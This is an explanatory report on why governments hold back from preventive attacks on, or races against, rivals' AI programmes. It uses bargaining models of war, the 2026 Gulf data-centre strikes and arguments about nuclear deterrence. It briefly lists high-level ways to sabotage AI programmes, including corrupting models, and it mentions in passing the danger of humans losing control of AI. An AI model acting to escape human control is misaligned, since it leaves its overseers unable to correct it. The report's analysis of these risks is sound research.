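# Why states hold back from attacking or racing rivals over artificial intelligence

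## What preventive and competitive action mean, and why AI raises the question

Governments sometimes use force or sabotage against a rival that poses no immediate danger, because they expect the rival to be stronger and harder to resist later. Scholars of international relations call this preventive action. They have studied it mainly through wars between rising and declining powers and through attacks on nuclear programmes, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a new case. Some strategists argue that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI system could permanently dominate every other country. A government that believed this about a rival's AI programme would have a motive to attack the programme, or to speed up its own and skimp on safety. Yet by early December 2026 no government had openly attacked a rival's leading AI programme for that reason.

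### Preventive, pre-emptive and competitive action

A preventive action is force or sabotage that a government uses to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. For example, in June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, to keep Iraq from using it to build nuclear weapons. Iraq had no such weapons, and the reactor had not yet started up.

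In a pre-emptive action, by contrast, a government uses force because it believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, although historians still dispute how close Egypt was to attacking.

Competitive action is any step short of attack that a government takes to gain an advantage over a rival, such as speeding up its own AI development, cutting safety work or denying the rival something it needs. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

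The difference between prevention and pre-emption matters legally. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Even if a rival is about to finish a powerful AI system, that does not mean it is about to attack anyone, so a strike to stop it from finishing would be preventive.

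Preventive and competitive actions can share the aim of making a rival weaker in future and differ only in their means. Refusing to sell a country chips and bombing its data centers both leave it with less computing power, but only the bombing is an act of force. Mueller counts cyberattacks as preventive action, along with armed force, and treats the ordinary tools of peaceful competition as competitive action. His definition is deliberately looser than the standard one, in which a preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. A secret operation to corrupt a rival's software would hardly count as a war in that sense.

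### What a government could do to a rival's AI effort

The most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models, depend on a chain of physical and human inputs. Foundries make specialised chips, data centres house them in vast numbers, power stations supply the electricity, and researchers use all of this to train a model. The finished model is a set of computer files, so a thief who gains access to it can copy it. Mueller lists nearly every link in this chain as a possible target, including researchers and investors.

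One of the milder measures a government can take is to withhold inputs, such as chips, from a rival. Export controls on chips are public and easy to reverse, and they slow a rival without physical action on its territory. The United States has applied them inconsistently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite its decision to let the American chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. They see the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved like a state in a race.

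Espionage is another option, and it can substitute for attack, since a government that expects to copy its rival's work has some reason to let that work continue. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content for American firms to reach a breakthrough first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. Sabotaging the research would then defeat their purpose, and stealing it would be the priority. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

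Covert disruption goes further. An intelligence service might break into a data centre's control systems, tamper with a component before delivery, corrupt a model, or threaten or kill a researcher. A state could go further still and attack openly, most likely with long-range missiles.

In Mueller's account, two properties matter most when a government chooses among these options: how destructive and outrageous the act is, which shapes how the victim might respond, and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. A missile strike leaves little doubt, whereas a burnt-out cooling system might be an accident. Restraint looks stranger given his further point that some ways of attacking an AI programme need so little investment that there is little incentive not to try them, even if they will probably fail.

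### Why AI raises the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks, though definitions vary. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require the system to do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Mueller also requires that it be able to improve itself without human help. This condition is important because self-improvement would suddenly turn a modest lead into a very large one.

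Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks; Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or field mice. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so recent official American statements often mean something much more ordinary by it.)

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) specifies that the holder must be able to sustain the advantage indefinitely, so a country that pulls ahead for two years before its rivals catch up has not gained one.

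The argument for alarm is that a small early lead in AI could grow into a large one. AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems. As they take over more of it, each generation could help produce the next one faster, a feedback loop that many writers call an intelligence explosion. The country with the better systems would then improve them faster than its rivals could improve theirs.

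The leading state would still have to turn its AI systems into power, and Mueller lists four ways advocates of the idea expect this to happen. The state might gain weapons and cyberattacks that other states could not defend against. It might build defences able to stop even a large nuclear strike. Its economy might grow fast enough to change the global distribution of power. It might also learn to manipulate a rival's politics.

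If a government that is behind in AI waits, it may face a state able to overthrow it at will, and it may never get another chance to resist. Patell and Guest call this outcome "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Promises of good behaviour offer limited comfort because the leading state could break them once it was strong enough. Scholars call this the commitment problem.

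A state might therefore take a dangerous step now to avoid being subjugated later. A government that thinks a sabotage campaign has a one-in-four chance of working and will bring harsh retaliation might still go ahead if it were certain that waiting would lead to its own destruction. It probably would not if it thought that outcome remote. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a state might do so again to deny a rival a decisive advantage.

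Every step in this argument has its critics. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state dominance, because the state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost. Several scholars doubt that any AI could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. But the risk of attack depends more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right, a point central to Mueller's analysis. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, yet they still expect the danger of preventive action to rise if foreign governments come to fear one.

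The same goes for beliefs about who controls the technology. Patell and Guest argue that a foreign government may see American frontier models as part of a national programme, even though private companies build them. They cite research on AlphaGo, a system from the company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

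### The puzzle

Some people in Washington talk as if the stakes were this high. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The possibility of attack is now also discussed in public. Under one proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it. In August 2026, a CNAS report urged the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres.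 That headline is much stronger than the report's recommendation, which is to rehearse a decision about preventive action.

If so many people believe the claim, or say they do, why has no state attacked another's frontier AI programme because of it?

The nearest thing to a counterexample occurred in the Persian Gulf in early March 2026, when Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres during the war with Iran, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. By August, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran that American forces hit in response. In mid-September,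 Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline.

These attacks show that data centres are not off limits and that a drone can put one out of action for months. Iran justified the strikes by pointing to the help that Amazon's cloud services give American military and intelligence work, which Kahn reports included running an AI model for some intelligence functions. CNN adds a second purpose, which was to cause economic pain for the Gulf states and the United States. Iran was hitting things that its enemy already used or valued, in a war already under way, and neither purpose involved keeping the United States from reaching superintelligence. Mueller had already distinguished such cases from preventive attack, noting that in a war over Taiwan, for example, either side might strike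 the other's AI industry simply to weaken or coerce its enemy.

Secret action is harder to rule out. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that security officials and data-centre operators reported to the consultancy Gladstone AI. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a single component whose failure would have shut a similar facility for months. The article doesn't identify the attackers or their motives, so it is weak evidence of a preventive campaign. Still, it means that the puzzle of why states hold back covers only publicly known attacks.

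Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be most likely once a rival's systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. If they are right, years of peace beforehand are weak evidence of what governments would do then. It is also unclear whether the governments concerned hold the belief firmly enough to act on it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that China is racing towards it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Researchers who have studied the danger of preventive conflict disagree widely about how likely it is.

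### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint is a government's choice not to take a preventive or competitive action open to it. With AI, these choices arise at different times and for different governments.

The puzzle is why states choose not to attack. A state that is behind and afraid of what is coming most obviously faces this choice, but a leading state faces it too. Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might strike others to preserve its advantage, and the exercise CNAS proposes concerns a US attempt to stop China.

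Not racing means choosing not to speed up development, cut safety work or restrict a rival's supplies, even when doing so might bring an advantage. Both sides face this choice throughout, often with poor information about what the other is doing.

Only a government that has already won a decisive advantage can choose not to exploit it, by leaving its rivals' independence intact. Patell and Guest use "restraint" only for this case, and specifically for a US strategy of not threatening its adversaries' existence even with AI that would make doing so easy. Their term does not cover a decision never to build such a system, which this report classes as not racing.

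When one country races, its rival has more to fear and more reason to consider an attack. A believable promise not to exploit a lead reduces both. Patell and Guest argue that such a promise would serve the United States' interest by making preventive war less likely, though they claim only that the strategy deserves to be weighed against the alternatives. They see a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

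Researchers explain restraint by doubts about how much power AI will bring, by an attack's low chance of success and the serious harm it would bring, by leaders' attitudes to risk, by their reading of a rival's intentions, and by domestic politics. Other work examines how promises, verification and diplomacy could turn one side's restraint into cooperation. Most of this literature concerns the United States and China, usually with the United States ahead in AI, but Mueller thinks most of his analysis would also apply to other attackers.

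## The bargaining model: when a state gains by waiting

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war between them would end would both do better to agree on that outcome in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory on this observation. He argued that anyone who explains a war between rational leaders must say what stopped them from finding a deal or from trusting one. The theory also helps to explain restraint, because it identifies when a government that fears a rival's future strength still does better to leave that rival alone.

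In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Neither will accept less than $30, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to a fight. Fearon calls this set of possible agreements the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs of war. Better odds for one side shift the range but do not close it. A player with a 70 per cent chance of winning would demand at least $50, and the other would still accept as little as $10.

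The result holds if leaders do not enjoy gambling, and if the two sides can divide the thing in dispute or pay each other for it. Fearon sees two main reasons the sides might still fail to reach a deal. The first is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to bluff about it. Before their war of 1904–5, Japan understood the two armies much better than Russia did. But Russia would not have believed a Japanese boast, and backing it up by explaining the war plan would have ruined the plan. The second is the commitment problem, the risk that one side will later break the deal. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem.

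### Why a shift in power can break the deal

A state that is growing stronger wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it would gladly promise to be moderate later. Once it is strong, though, it can demand more, and its rival will have to concede or fight at worse odds. Both governments can foresee this, so the rival has little reason to believe the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival is unusually greedy.

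Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to promise moderation, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise, so proposing such a deal was pointless. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

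Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, set uncertainty aside and asked when states that knew everything about each other would still go to war. He thought earlier models, which explained war by uncertainty, gave an odd reading of some cases. In 1938, for example, British leaders were very unsure of Hitler's aims. Better information then made war more likely by making Britain more confident that it faced a government it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war in 1939.

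Powell argues that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even without uncertainty. To avoid war, the state that is weaker for now must offer its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. If it can't concede that much immediately, it must promise further concessions for later, when power will have shifted in its favor and it will no longer have a reason to make them. If what it can credibly offer is worth less to the stronger state than fighting, that state attacks while it still has the advantage.

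In Powell's simplest case, the shift in power is certain and both states care a great deal about the future. The declining state attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning a war and d is the share of the disputed benefits that war would destroy for good. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the state attacks when its chance of winning would fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it attack.

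### A condition for holding back

A two-period version makes the choice easier to follow and can include a chance that the power shift never comes. In each period the two states divide a prize worth 1, and the rising state makes the offers. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. With probability q, its chance of winning falls to p − Δ before the next period; otherwise it stays at p. War has a one-time cost of c for the declining state, and a war now settles who holds the prize in both periods. The declining state gives the second period a weight of δ, which is between 0 and 1.

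It is easiest to start from the end. In the second period the rising state offers just enough to keep its rival from fighting. If the shift has happened, fighting would bring the declining state p − Δ − c, and it receives that amount, or nothing if the figure is below zero. If the shift has not happened, it receives p − c. In the first period the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Attacking at once would bring p in the first period and δp in the second, less the cost of war. The declining state therefore refrains if

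1 + δ[q·max(0, p − Δ − c) + (1 − q)(p − c)] ≥ p(1 + δ) − c

The left side is the most that waiting can be worth, and the right side is the value of war now. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, which could fall to 20 per cent (p = 0.7 and Δ = 0.5), and let δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1. If the shift is certain, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, while war is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23, so the state attacks. The table shows how the choice changes with the other numbers.

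| Situation | q | Δ | c | Waiting, at best | War now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, large shift | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.23 | Attack |
| Doubtful shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.315 | 1.23 | Refrain |
| Smaller shift | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.315 | 1.23 | Refrain |
| War costs twice as much | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.13 | Attack |
| War costs four times as much | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | Refrain |

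Doubt that the shift will happen is a strong source of restraint. With the other numbers as in the first row, the declining state refrains whenever it puts the chance of the shift below about 69 per cent. That matters for AI because the feared shift depends on several uncertain steps. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a government was 80 per cent sure that such an advantage is possible, and 80 per cent sure that, if it is, the United States is on course to gain it. Even if the government was certain that the United States would then threaten its survival, it would put q at 0.64 and hold back in this example.

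A slow shift has the same effect as a small one, because less of it happens before the rising state has to make its next offer. If only half the fall happens by the second period, Δ is 0.25 and the declining state does better by waiting.

The effect of the cost of war is less straightforward. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the comparison, because the rising state will later demand more from a state that finds war more costly. The declining state holds back only when the cost is so high that it has almost nothing left to lose by waiting. Even then, the result depends on the formula's floor of zero, which means that a dominant rival can take the whole prize but do nothing worse. In the last row, if the rival could impose any terms short of making the other state prefer to fight, waiting would bring only 0.82 and the declining state would attack. People who fear that a country with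 superintelligence could end another's independence have in mind something like this worse outcome.

War also deters a state more if the harm lasts. Harm suffered only once is small compared with a long stream of later benefits, so it hardly deters a patient state in Fearon's model, which has infinitely many periods. In Powell's version, the damage recurs in every period and deters far more. A government thinking of attacking a rival's AI programme would therefore need to consider how long the harm from retaliation would last, as well as how severe it would be.

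All the figures for waiting assume that the rising state makes a very large concession, giving up the entire prize in the first period. In the doubtful case, it must give up at least 91.5 per cent to prevent an attack. The two-period model may also overstate how effective concessions are, because it lets the rising state give away half of everything before the shift in power arrives. In a longer contest, one period's concession would count for much less.

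The rising state could instead limit its own growth. If it could reliably hold Δ to 0.34 rather than 0.5, its rival would hold back even if the shift were certain. Fearon cites the European practice of "compensation" as a precedent. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it. He notes that this works only if states can reliably transfer or limit the sources of military power.

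Concessions do least to restrain a state that is already dominant, because its rival has little left to give. If p rises to 0.9 in the doubtful case, war brings the state 1.61 and waiting brings 1.495, so it attacks where a weaker state would have held back. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The limited value of concessions to a dominant state is one possible reason for this difference.

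Waiting can also be expensive. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States might have to stay ready indefinitely to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict in return. He feared that the expense could drive the country to war or dictatorship, and he asked whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell takes the letter as evidence of a separate route to war, in which deterrence works but costs too much to maintain. In the doubtful case in the table, waiting beats war by only 0.085, so war would be the better choice if arms cost more than that and victory would remove the expense.

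### Hidden programmes and imperfect intelligence

So far we have taken the power shift as given, as it might be if it came from faster economic growth. But governments decide whether to start weapons programmes. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments of this kind. They show that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with finished weapons. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors later found Iraq had given up years before.

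Sometimes states know that a rival's programme exists but not how far it has got. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states bargaining while a new military technology spreads by chance. In the model, a state that alone has the technology has reason to attack only if losing its advantage would outweigh both sides' combined costs of war. Even then, it will not attack if the other side is unlikely to acquire the technology soon.

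When a rival's chance of completing the technology rises over time, the case for attacking grows with it. The state that already has the technology can therefore put off war and watch, hoping to act before its rival finishes, though the rival may finish early. Concealment helps the rival because a government that can't see its progress doesn't know when to strike. That government suspects the rival might finish in any of many years, so the danger may never seem urgent.

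Bas and Coe apply this to the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note: "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Yet the United States took no military action to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the Soviets tested one three years later. Bas and Coe think one reason was that the Americans expected Soviet scientists to need much longer. Other explanations emphasize that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one. We can't tell from this case alone which explanation is right, but it illustrates how a state can hold back because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

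In the model, war can also break out before either side has the technology, if the expected shift in power is lopsided or if both sides expect a war once one of them has it. Bas and Coe suggest that fear of Israel's nuclear programme contributed in this way to the Six-Day War of 1967, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that chooses whether to invest in nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its progress only imperfectly. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the rival waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Much depends on chance, which can produce surprise successes, crises over suspected progress and possibly wars fought by mistake. Bas and Coe compare the model with the historical record and find that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates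 of that progress explain how most such confrontations went.

In Bas and Coe's model, a war can begin by mistake even when the state watching a rival's weapons programme receives no news. The programme has an early stage and a final stage, and the longer the watching state hears nothing, the more it suspects that the final stage has begun. Suppose a programme has a one-in-five chance each year of entering its final stage and, from that year on, a two-in-five chance each year of producing a weapon. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the watching state should put the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 13 per cent after one silent year, 26 per cent after three and 31 per cent after five. A government prepared to attack at 30 per cent would then do so, although the programme would still be more than twice as likely to be in its early stage. With these numbers the estimate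 never passes 37.5 per cent, because a programme that had reached the final stage long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now. If the final stage is as slow as the early one, or slower, the estimate climbs towards certainty.

Bas and Coe also conclude that measures meant to prevent proliferation, such as delaying a programme or monitoring it more closely, may encourage it instead. A plausible reason is that a government with good intelligence, or one that expects slow progress, can put off an attack, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state running it. With AI, too, better intelligence about a rival's data centres might prevent an attack based on a false alarm but also make it less risky for the rival to start a programme.

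### What the model leaves out

The declining state in these models weighs probabilities calmly, which leaders often fail to do. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, particularly when they exclude diplomatic officials from the assessment or when the leader has no combat experience. This false certainty can make war more likely. In the worked example, a leader who correctly put the chance of a shift at 60 per cent would hold back, but one who treated the shift as certain would attack.

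Fearon accepts that irrationality matters, and that some leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while other people suffer its harms. He replies to critics who stress these factors that nobody can judge how much they matter without first working out what rational states would do. He also offers some evidence against purely rational accounts. If leaders reasoned rationally, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that they were less likely to win than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

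A state also does not always act as a single person would. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects victory in a war to strengthen its hold on office. Such a faction may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what peace would preserve, even if the country as a whole would lose by fighting.

A government that wrecked its rival's AI programme but suffered heavy losses itself might let a third country take the lead, which would make the attack worth less than if only two states were competing. The target's allies could add to the attacker's losses, though the attacker's own allies could reduce them.

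*War Is in the Error Term* makes a more basic objection, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this. There is never a world government to enforce agreements, and states always have secrets, so neither fact can explain why war breaks out in one case and not another. He answered that the models identify things that do vary, such as the size of a power shift relative to the cost of fighting. These factors show what makes an attack more likely, but they are far from enough to predict one.

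Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how wars end. A state that fights because it cannot trust any future deal has no clear reason to stop before destroying its rival, yet most wars end before that point. The objection also applies to AI, since striking a data centre or corrupting a model would not settle anything permanently. Bas and Coe (2012) reply to a similar point by arguing that a limited attack would happen for the same reasons as a full war, and that a government would choose between the two by comparing the losses from each. The limited attack would presumably do less damage, but the attacker might have to repeat it.

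The basic model also assumes that the two states' goals are incompatible. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead lets each state be unsure whether their interests conflict. In its model, the declining state can contain the rising one in limited ways short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. That evidence can be good enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large. A rational state in the model starts a preventive war only if it knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

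## How much power leaders expect AI to give a rival

In the bargaining model, a government has a reason to wait if it doubts that its rival will become much stronger. Whether leaders attack a rival's AI programme therefore depends partly on how much power they expect AI to give that rival, how quickly, and for how long.

### What would make an attack seem worthwhile

In 2025 Burdette and Demelash, writing for RAND, applied research on preventive war to AGI. They left aside whether AGI is technically close and asked what rapid progress towards it would mean for international stability. They published a working paper and then a final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables at the centre of the final version:

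- the kind of power shift that leaders expect
- how well the available means of prevention would work
- what those means would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. An attack is less likely if AI spreads gradually through economies and armed forces because, as Clark explains, a state that has fallen behind may feel it has time to catch up.

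Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely after working through three scenarios for preventive military action. One reason to agree is that a leader would have to believe several things at once before going to war. According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on war if they thought AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to think that force could prevent this without setting off a general war that would destroy them anyway. A leader who seriously doubts any of these points has a reason to hold back. The finding is a judgement based on theory and history, so it doesn't include a numerical estimate of the risk.

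Their variables also suggest possible reasons for their other main finding, that a state is likelier to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. A state with AGI would know from experience what the technology could do, so it would be surer what a rival stood to gain. It might also have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation. A state without AGI would have to guess at the danger, and the rival it attacked might soon become much stronger. An attack to keep a monopoly could still be unlikely, though, since the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without a war.

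The summary of the study's working paper compares the likelihood of preventive *wars*, while the final version's summary compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*. Both summaries say only that war is improbable. A government could sabotage a data centre without starting a war, so this finding doesn't clearly cover sabotage.

### Why nuclear weapons might outlast a lead in AI

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, each has reason to doubt that the other could use AI to subjugate it. In his view, even a country with superintelligence would find it too dangerous to invade a country that could destroy some of its cities.

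Before nuclear weapons, a state could usually inflict the most harm on an enemy's population only after defeating its army. A nuclear-armed state does not need to defeat the army first, so the size of its own army and economy matters much less to its survival. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI would gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

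Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more may outbid a stronger one. Fearon accepts that AGI could still help a country fight non-nuclear opponents, or take territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital. A government that expected only losses like these from a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack than one that expected to be overthrown.

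To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, stop the rival from launching them, or shoot them down. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed all three methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on global risks.

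Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but it would have to do so across tens of millions of square miles while the other side jammed its sensors and played recordings of submarines as decoys.

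Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. The defender could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

The attacker would need to find nearly everything at once. Suppose it had to destroy 200 launchers and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all would be only 13 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

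A cyberattack on a rival's command network might at least delay retaliation, and Winter-Levy calls this the most uncertain part of the problem. But governments have prepared for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system intended to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out its leadership.

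Missile defence is harder still, because decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says a system under discussion in the United States could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's territory in advance, and points out that Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

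### What intelligence cannot do in war

Fearon objects to the reply that a superintelligence would solve all these problems. If people may credit it with any power that physics allows, Fearon argues, they can no longer discuss policy sensibly, because they could imagine endless threats with no defence against any of them. Racing to build such a machine would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

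He therefore looks for limits that would apply however intelligent an AI system became. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, an opponent can't predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. Many events in war also depend on more interactions than anyone could observe. An AI system couldn't predict whether a war in 2028 would turn nuclear, just as it couldn't predict next week's lottery numbers.

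Organisations impose another limit. An AI system might design a superb swarm of drones, but people would still have to build factories, agree on budgets and train an army to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, makes the same point in an interview for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), when he compares AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. This limit slows a shift in power but doesn't prevent it, and it would weaken if machines did more of the building and planning.

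The lack of any realistic test is the limit that bears most directly on restraint. A navy can practise finding its own submarines, but no country can rehearse destroying another's whole nuclear force at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons and rated the list as completely certain. A president who acted on the list would risk losing several cities if it were wrong.

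### The case for a fast and lasting lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposing view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere. But he thinks whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because superintelligence would speed up work on every other technology.

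The blogger pimpale describes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* how this could threaten nuclear forces. AI would make large structures in space much cheaper and accelerate military research. A state could then track submarines and mobile launchers from orbit, aim its missiles more precisely and shoot down any missiles its rival fired back. Together, if a first strike missed 10 of 200 missiles and defences stopped eight of those, two would get through. An attacker might find that more tolerable than the result of a first strike or defences alone. But two missiles could still destroy cities, which is enough for Fearon's argument to hold.

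Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because many of his countermeasures take time. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace. The United States is planning a class of twelve nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one began its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. The tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption, and faster research could also help hide submarines, but a country without comparable AI might not get that help in time.

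A state has temporarily gained an edge over a rival's deterrent before. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. That advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Lalwani concedes, though, that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus" on deterrence.

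Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can settle the matter by listing countermeasures, which they compare to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable just because it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. They make this point about the danger of losing control of AI, but it applies equally to weapons that nobody has yet imagined. It is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but a much weaker reason for a leader to attack, because it leaves open how likely such weapons are and when they might arrive.

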